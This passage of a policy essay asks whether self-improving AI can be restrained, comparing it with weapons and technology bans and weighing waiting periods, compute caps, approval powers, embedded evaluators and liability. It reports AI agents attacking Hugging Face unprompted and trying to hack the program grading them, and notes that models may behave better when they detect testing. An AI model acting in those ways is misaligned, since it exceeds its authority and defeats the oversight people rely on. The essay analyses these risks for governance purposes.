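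Inspectors had less success with governments that lied. In August 2013 Syrian forces killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus with rockets containing the nerve agent sarin. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some back, and international investigators blamed it for another sarin attack in 2017. After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors estimated that Syria might have more than 100 suspect sites, compared with the 27 he had declared. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 attack in Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, although Russia had supposedly destroyed all its chemical weapons the year before.

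Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. If the inspectors found nothing, the government that made the accusation would look foolish and might have to accept an inspection in return.

Inspection probably reduced the scale of cheating, though it didn't end it. The Soviet biological programme grew for more than fifteen years under a treaty that banned it, while outsiders could only suspect what was happening. Assad gave up most of his chemical stockpile and had to hide the rest. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union was far more powerful than Syria, and using gas on a town attracts more attention than storing germs in a laboratory.

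States may also have held back because chemical and biological weapons aren't very useful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that they are unreliable and hard to control, that conventional weapons can do most of the same jobs, and that there is a strong taboo against them. This is persuasive for gas, since the wind can blow it back and soldiers can wear masks. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on them even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

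### Japan and the gun

The best-known story of a country giving up a useful weapon is mostly wrong. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. Japan had fought its civil wars with large numbers of guns, some arguably better than Europe's. Kirkus Reviews called the change "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock", and Maas includes a 250-year firearms ban in his list of restrained technologies.

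Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but his officials mainly wanted swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. Farmers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, four years after the Japanese had supposedly turned away from guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had only 200. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that people mostly regarded such guns as farm tools and came to see them clearly as weapons only from the 1840s.

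Gun-making did decline steeply. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made almost 3,900 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700. Peace may have left people with little use for new guns. But Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), gives Perrin some support by arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation.

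Both explanations could be partly true, since peace reduced demand and the shoguns had good reason to stop regional lords from rearming. But even on Astroth's account, one ruler had defeated his rivals and then controlled what they could buy, so this wasn't a case of rivals agreeing to give up a weapon.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Some rights groups worry that the technology will advance faster than diplomacy. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones that can attack on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. If Hughes was right about technological momentum, states will find it harder to agree on limits once armies have built their plans and factories around these weapons.

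On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to draft international rules on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the rules will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

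The convention has succeeded before. In 1995 its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had put them into wide use. But few commanders expected such lasers to win a war. Autonomous weapons are more tempting, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need the link.

Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the UN framework. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated their treaty that way in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined it, though the United States, Russia and China didn't. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which had kept landmines and used them on a vast scale in Ukraine, and they no longer wanted to do without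 the weapon themselves.

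## How far the historical cases apply to self-improving AI

Restraint that works in one set of circumstances can fail in another. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did without landmines while they felt safe, but changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine. The historical cases are therefore evidence about self-improving AI only to the extent that its circumstances are similar. The hopeful argument is that certain features of tempting technologies have allowed people to hold them back before, and that AI has enough of the same features. This argument fails if something else explains the restraint or if AI has too few of those features.

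### Seven features that help

A rule is easier to enforce when few actors can do the work it restricts, especially if that work needs a scarce material or a building visible to satellites. People are more willing to stop if they see the harm before they depend on the technology. They give up less by stopping if the technology would have earned its owner little or if something else does the same job. A clear line between allowed and forbidden work is harder to cross gradually. Inspectors can also reassure each side that the other has stopped.

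In the table, "yes" means a feature is present and makes restraint easier. The ratings are rough judgements, and those for AI describe late 2026.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | New US reactors | Geoengineering tests | Embryo editing | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Partly: dozens of states | No: many laboratories | Yes: large utilities | No: even a start-up can launch balloons | No: many clinics | Yes: a few companies, for now |
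| Scarce, visible inputs | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | No: ordinary equipment | Yes: huge building sites | Partly: cheap materials, open-air launches | No: cheap laboratory tools | Partly: large data centres, but also small experiments |
| Harm seen early | Yes: Hiroshima | Yes: familiar diseases | Partly: rare accidents | Partly: predicted, not observed | Yes: risk to the child | Partly: experts disagree |
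| Modest private gain | No: deters invasion | Partly: unreliable weapons | Yes: gas costs about the same | Yes: hardly any market for cooling | Yes: few customers so far | No: enormous expected profit |
| Substitutes | Partly: a powerful ally | Yes: other weapons | Yes: coal and gas | Partly: costlier emission cuts | Yes: embryo testing | Partly: slower research led by people |
| Clear line | Partly: reactors use enriched uranium too | No: vaccine work looks similar | Yes: no licence, no reactor | Yes: indoors or outdoors | Yes: starting a pregnancy | No: coding help shades into full RSI |
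| Feasible inspection | Partly: works at declared sites | No: same tanks as for vaccines | Yes: inspectors at every plant | Partly: large releases are visible | No: private clinics | Partly: chips, but not ideas |

The restraints on geoengineering tests and embryo editing have lasted more than a decade, although many people could have broken them and hardly anyone was checking. Anyone who broke them stood to gain little. Nuclear weapons offered governments far more, and ten countries have built them even though the material is so hard to get. This suggests that private gain matters more than the other features, which would make AI harder to restrain. But with seven features and only five cases, many weightings of the features would fit all five outcomes and still give different predictions about AI.

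*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI worse on most of them, though these ratings are one person's judgement. It adds that chemical and biological weapons carry a stigma, whereas building the best AI brings prestige. AI has both military and commercial value, so companies would still compete if governments stopped competing, and governments might push companies to continue if the companies agreed to stop. The paper rates AI's substitutes as "none", which is too harsh for self-improving AI because people with AI assistants can do the same research more slowly. That might satisfy a company without rivals, but it is a poor substitute for a company in a race.

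### Chips, models and ideas

Chips are the best reason to compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of their computing power. (This Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.) Governments could therefore track chips roughly as they track uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes the limits of the comparison. Chips give off no radiation to detect, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to releasing a trained model.

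A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The number needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power required by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 100 after about six years at the slowest rate, or about 20 months at the fastest. By contrast, a simple uranium bomb still takes tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945.

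South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but nobody yet knows how a company could prove that it had deleted a model. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Peter Barnett lists 15 developments, such as the spread of untracked chips, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and he rates only four as reversible.

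Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Scher, who works at the same institute, knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project would still need a big data centre to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

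Skilled people are also scarce. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to the most advanced AI, and Drago mentions that one of them turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. A government could keep track of that many people. But automated AI research would remove this limit, because once a model can do a leading researcher's job, anyone with a copy has as many researchers as their chips can run. So one of the two shortages that make AI look controllable today would end at about the time full RSI became feasible.

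### Small steps, each of them profitable

Self-improving AI has no clear threshold like the one in embryo editing, where a doctor either starts a pregnancy or doesn't. Developers can get from a model that fixes bugs to one that builds its successor in small steps, most of them profitable. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that past projects were easier to give up when they took a long time, might never pay off and had no profitable use along the way. For example, American engineers worked for years on a nuclear-powered aircraft that would have been no use until it flew. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model while they work on the next.

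Outsiders may not be able to see the steps either. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies an argument by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who think arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition. If inspectors can't tell from outside what a machine is doing, they have to look inside, where they will also see secrets the owner wants to keep.

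A rule doesn't have to follow a natural dividing line, however. The FAA's proposed noise limit for supersonic aircraft is a number that officials chose, and it can work because a microphone can measure the boom. A limit on automated research would need a quantity that outsiders could measure as easily. At present, most figures on how much research AI does come from the AI companies themselves.

There may also be less early warning of harm from AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that people usually discover a technology's harms by using it. Governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima and the Chemical Weapons Convention 78 years after the first large gas attacks, so they had time to learn from those attacks. Full RSI could be dangerous inside the company that built it, before it had any customers. Peter Barnett adds that the danger of a model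 that automates research may be less obvious than that of a model that can do great harm directly, and that nobody knows how to recognise a point of no return in advance.

### "Nobody has given up anything worth this much"

Sceptics about restraint object that none of the technologies people held back offered wealth or power comparable to that of self-improving AI. The three that Heninger studied may have been worth about $10 billion to any one actor. Anthropic's sales alone are running at about $68 billion a year, and its investors expect far more. Sales aren't profit, but AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A government might hope for a military lead as well.

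Defenders reply that people often expected enormous benefits from technologies they later restrained. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, said that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". An investor at the time could have argued that no country would give up such a benefit. This is a fair reason to distrust today's forecasts about AI. But nuclear electricity turned out to be expensive, partly because of the rules, and utilities lost interest, which may have made it possible to restrain reactors. The reactors are therefore a poor guide if self-improving AI earns what its investors hope, though restraint will be easier if it disappoints them.

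Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic forces are generally weaker than people assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The vaccine ban is an example of restraint, though patients, rather than a company, would have received most of the lost benefit. The penicillin case shows that a great opportunity can go unused for a decade through neglect, but people are not neglecting AI.

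Grace's better argument is that an AI that would probably destroy its makers has negative value to them, so they could build it only by mistake. Preventing this would then require making developers aware of the danger, with no economic pressure to overcome. I think this is right, but developers disagree about the danger, and a single capable developer that wrongly judged such an AI to be safe could still build it.

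A single defector may be enough to defeat a restraint on self-improving AI. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many cuts the risk by about half. But a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone. If one defector is enough to count as failure, most of the restraints in the table failed: He Jiankui edited embryos, Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide and the Soviet Union made weapons out of anthrax. One reply is that He needed only cheap tools and a few willing couples, while anyone who defied a ban on full RSI today would need a data centre that others could probably find. That reply gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

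### Stopping innovation and stopping spread

Heninger responds to the worry about defectors by arguing that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, which copying a working design doesn't require. He adds that countries that flout international norms seldom attract the best researchers.

Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. By Heninger's count, only the United States and France developed them independently, and the other nuclear powers had help or stole what they needed. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Heninger's explanation is that the best medical research stayed in the West despite its stricter rules.

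If he is right, a ban would also slow the fall in training costs, since money and talent would move to other industries. Scher offers a speculative guess that criminalising such research worldwide would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level. If effort dropped to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 100,000 chips to 100 would take about 60 years instead of six, or 17 years instead of 20 months. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and use AI to pursue them.

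Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that software is easy to transmit. AI researchers also work in more than one cluster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shook confidence in the American lead in early 2025, so rules that bound only American companies would leave strong researchers at work elsewhere. Parts of the technology, such as models that write code and run experiments, are already in use around the world. Holding those back would mean stopping their spread, which is harder than preventing their development. The step from these models to full RSI may still need new ideas. Heninger's argument holds for that step, though it weakens as companies get closer to it.

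### Why the list isn't a probability

The share of restrained technologies on a list such as Maas's is not a reliable estimate of the chance of restraint, because it depends mostly on how the compiler searched. If people had held back 100 of 1,000 tempting and dangerous technologies, the true share would be 10%. But a researcher looking for restraint might find 50 of the restrained technologies and note 45 of the others for comparison, which would give 53%. Another who started from famous technologies might find 450 that people built and remember only 10 that they didn't, which would give 2%.

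Even the true share would be a poor forecast for AI, because it would average over technologies as different as cloned pets and hydrogen bombs. The cases also aren't independent. The taboos on embryo editing and human cloning, for example, grew out of the same debates. Hatz collects similar warnings from historians of the nuclear age, who point out that there was only one such period to study and that nobody can rerun the 1940s with different decisions. She argues that the comparison is still useful for finding out what fails. For example, a treaty on AI without inspections could fail for the same reason the Biological Weapons Convention did.

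A single good counterexample, such as Germany's closure of working reactors, refutes the claim that people always use a valuable technology once they have it. But it is much weaker evidence about a technology that would give its owner a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute. Nuclear weapons are the closest match, and the countries that gave them up did so after others had built them. The cases include no example of everyone forgoing such a technology. But people who doubt that restraint is possible don't have many cases either. Guns and steamships gave their owners great advantages, but few people thought they endangered the whole world. The bomb is almost the only technology that experts recognised beforehand as both decisive and a danger to everyone, and the first country to build it was fighting a world war.

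## Rules that could slow or limit automated AI research

Most of the leading AI developers in 2026 are American companies, so one government could impose the same rule on nearly all of them. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb, by contrast, feared a wartime enemy that no American law could restrain. A domestic rule would cause only a limited delay, because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But it would apply to the companies closest to full RSI.

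The argument for inevitability depends on the assumptions that self-improving AI is feasible and profitable, that many actors can build it, and that nothing binds them all. Most of the proposed rules target the last assumption. Liability could make the technology less profitable, and limits on computing power could also make it infeasible, because a company can't build a system without the chips for it.

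### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. By September 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

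His September essay set out three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

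In November Amodei turned the parts that one country could carry out into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier AI company. A speed limit would prevent full RSI. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

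He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether stopping is feasible. Amodei's own proposals imply that a halt within one country is possible, because a government with the power to block dangerous training runs could also stop AI development there. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

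Pacing is therefore a much weaker demand than pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that the driver can't turn off.

Twenty-two researchers made a broader case for new rules in September. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask whether progress would speed up or fade once AI did all the research. Their answer depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of new discoveries grows faster than the automated workforce, and progress fades. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2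 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *r* rest on limited data. But legislatures seldom pass anything in five weeks, so Chan and colleagues recommend preparing rules in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. Governments would first need better information. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Anthropic already publishes the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26%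 in August.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend this substantially. In the meantime, the company could test the new model and keep using its older models for research.

Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The table shows the month each model would be ready.

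| Model | No wait | Half-month wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 14 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15 |

Without a wait, the gaps keep halving, so the company would finish any number of models before the twelfth month ends. Chips and experiments would slow a real company down long before that, but the example shows why a wait has more effect as research gets faster. With a two-month wait, research can go no faster than two-month-old models allow, so the second model arrives one month late and the fifth more than three months late.

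The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these estimates the wait he proposes would provide less than half a year. The agency would have to extend it a great deal to provide the time he wants.

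Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to investors' pressure to release new models. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and white-collar work about four weeks later. He also thinks the wait would be useful practice.

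The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is far less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from the point at which nobody can stop it. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days of delay, and less in practice because older models would keep working during each wait. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

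Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. They could both be right. Six weeks is a large share of a company's lead, but Anthropic's researchers will keep looking for better methods during the delay and can use what they find in the training run, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

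The delay shows that a leading company can slow one part of its work without being punished immediately. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's trading may reflect other news. A few hours later, OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). One would hope for this response if the companies are in a stag hunt, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

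Enforcing a waiting period would be difficult because the company holds the evidence. An agency would need reliable logs of what each model had worked on, or its own staff on site. Companies could also exploit the definitions by improving a model in many steps, none of them "significant", or by declaring an early version finished so that the wait starts sooner. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own wait, but lessons from safety research may also help make the next model more capable. And if a company sold its new model before the wait ended, a rival's researchers could use it, unless the rule also bound customers.

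### Limits on computing power

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use for AI research and development, but not how much it may use to serve customers. Lifland prefers caps to Amodei's capability thresholds. One advantage of caps is that counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

Caps should also become more effective as AI takes over research. In Cotra's model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiments. If a law cut a company's research computing to a quarter while people did all the research, only the experiments would shrink, and discoveries would come half as fast. If AI agents did the research, they would need the same chips as the experiments, so labour would also fall to a quarter and discoveries would come a quarter as fast.

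How well a cap would work depends on whether experiments need ever more computing power as frontier training runs grow, which researchers haven't settled. If they do, a cap would slow research a lot, and an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues implies that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are enough, a company could still do a lot of research under the cap. One reason to doubt that a cap would work well is the finding that about half of the new methods in two large models came from work on fewer than eight chips.

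A regulator could check compliance with a cap on computing power using records from chip-makers, cloud providers and data centres. A company might try to get round the cap by renting chips abroad or by disguising research as customer service, since agents that answer customers' programming questions produce material that could be used to train the next model. A fixed cap would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year, the regulator would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep it equally strict. The cap would slow the search for such methods, but it wouldn't stop companies from using those that other people published.

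### Approval and the power to block

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company whose model passed a capability threshold would have to show matching progress in safety and security before going further. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for much the same thing on the day Amodei's November essay appeared. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the company. British regulators already place that burden on operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, who must submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough to run.

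Engineers writing a safety case for an oil platform can draw on decades of data about fires and failed valves. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems that build their successors, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current science. The AI Futures Project has therefore argued that safety cases are the wrong basis for pacing for now.

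A weak science of risk could lead to approvals that mean little or to a ban that nobody voted for. American officials banned supersonic flight over land because they couldn't identify an acceptable boom. An AI agency might likewise impose a ban if it feared blame for an accident, or approve everything if it feared blame for losing to China. Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, would accept something close to a ban. The institute wants countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. This avoids having to assess each model, but somebody would still have to decide when that work was finished.

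Requiring approval for AI research has little effect unless someone can refuse it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's support in June for giving government that power. In November he said it should cover internal training and use, where full RSI would happen, as well as commercial releases. Lifland sees many problems with the power but supports it because he trusts companies even less than government to weigh the public's interests against their own. A government could enforce a refusal with fines and court orders. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways for data centres to pause particular research jobs, so that an agency could act without switching off hospitals' and banks' AI services.

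A government could abuse this power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let it slow every company except a favourite. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. US states could provide another check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. A company then couldn't escape all regulation by winning over one administration, though it might have to satisfy several regulators.

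### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator checks whether a company is obeying these rules by working inside it, reading internal documents and talking to staff. This doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but waiting periods and many kinds of approval would be very hard to enforce without it. Chan and colleagues cite two American models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's supervision of national banks.

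Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill will fail, partly because of how they would be paid. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and rivals offer top engineers many times that. He thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work alongside will probably apply for jobs at the company, and that they would lose their independence if the company's backers paid them competitive salaries. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

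METR's autumn assessment partly supports both sides. Anthropic let it publish an unwelcome conclusion about how fast the company's models were improving, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator with legal rights could show such evidence to a regulator without publishing trade secrets. A levy on all frontier AI companies could pay the evaluators' salaries, and a ban on joining a company soon after inspecting it would reduce the temptation that worries Karpf. But the ban would also make it harder to recruit good evaluators, since few people have the skills.

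Karpf's larger objection is that the AI industry shouldn't design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He made it in September, when Amodei's first two steps relied heavily on company commitments. In November, Amodei partly addressed it by proposing binding law, mandatory evaluators and a government that can say no. But he still chose which rules to propose, and Anthropic already does much of what they would require. A legislature could reasonably use his proposals as evidence of what a frontier AI company would accept, while deciding for itself how strict to be.

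### Liability

Amodei wants AI companies that fail to take reasonable care to be liable for the resulting harm in proportion to their fault, even if they have obeyed a safety law. He also says liability alone isn't enough. Brakel warns governments against giving AI companies a "liability shield". The American nuclear industry received one in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors without that limit. If the threat of lawsuits was slowing nuclear power, it could also slow automated AI research.

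Courts enforcing liability would have to decide what reasonable care means in automated research. American courts can reject a company's defense that it did only what its competitors did. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received the weather forecast, even though most tugs didn't have them. Someone suing an AI company would still need to show that its carelessness caused the harm, using records that the company holds.

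No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one kind of carelessness causes small accidents a thousand times as often as it causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each small accident, careless companies would face the full expected cost of the catastrophe before it happened.

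This makes sense in theory, but nobody can measure how often small AI accidents would have turned into catastrophes. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, so a $10 billion award for a minor accident would be very unlikely to survive an appeal. The method would also fail if the first serious accident was the catastrophe itself.

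### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

Competition law makes it harder for the leading AI companies to agree to slow down without government help. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers could sue them for limiting output and recover three times their losses. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

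Concern for safety is a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. An American engineering society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that antitrust law assumes competition benefits the public, and that anyone who wants an exception for safety should ask Congress.

Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies to slow their research would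 differ from these cases because it would hold back something dangerous rather than equipment that protects people. But it could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, and a judge might struggle to tell which purpose mattered more.

Companies can still lawfully slow down if each decides independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in November. They can also lobby the government together. Congress could grant an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence in competition cases when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. American officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The simplest solution is a law that imposes the same limit on every company, because the companies then wouldn't need an agreement.

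### Developing the safer technology first

Governments can also change what developers work on. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For AI, this could mean paying for research into how to understand and control models before they can improve themselves. It could also mean favouring narrow systems over general ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has been very useful to biologists, but it can't write code or train another model.

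Chan and colleagues list ways to steer development, including tax incentives, prizes, reserved computing power and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before anyone has made it. In 2009, donors used a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind to get companies to supply pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. A similar promise could reward the first company to produce a reliable way of detecting deception in a model. Anthropic is also steering its own development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

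The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them are coming. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Society would be safer if the means of producing vaccines quickly came before the ability to design viruses quickly. So even someone who thinks every feasible technology will eventually appear has a reason to try to influence which ones come first.

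Steering alone may not make AI safe before full RSI arrives. Suppose making AI safe would take six years at the present rate, and full RSI is three years away. In the square-root model, doubling the number of safety researchers without giving them more chips would cut the six years to about 4.2, which is still too late. Finishing in three years would require four times as many researchers. AI agents could supply the extra labour, but they could also speed up the work that leads to full RSI. Steering therefore works best together with rules that slow the dangerous research.

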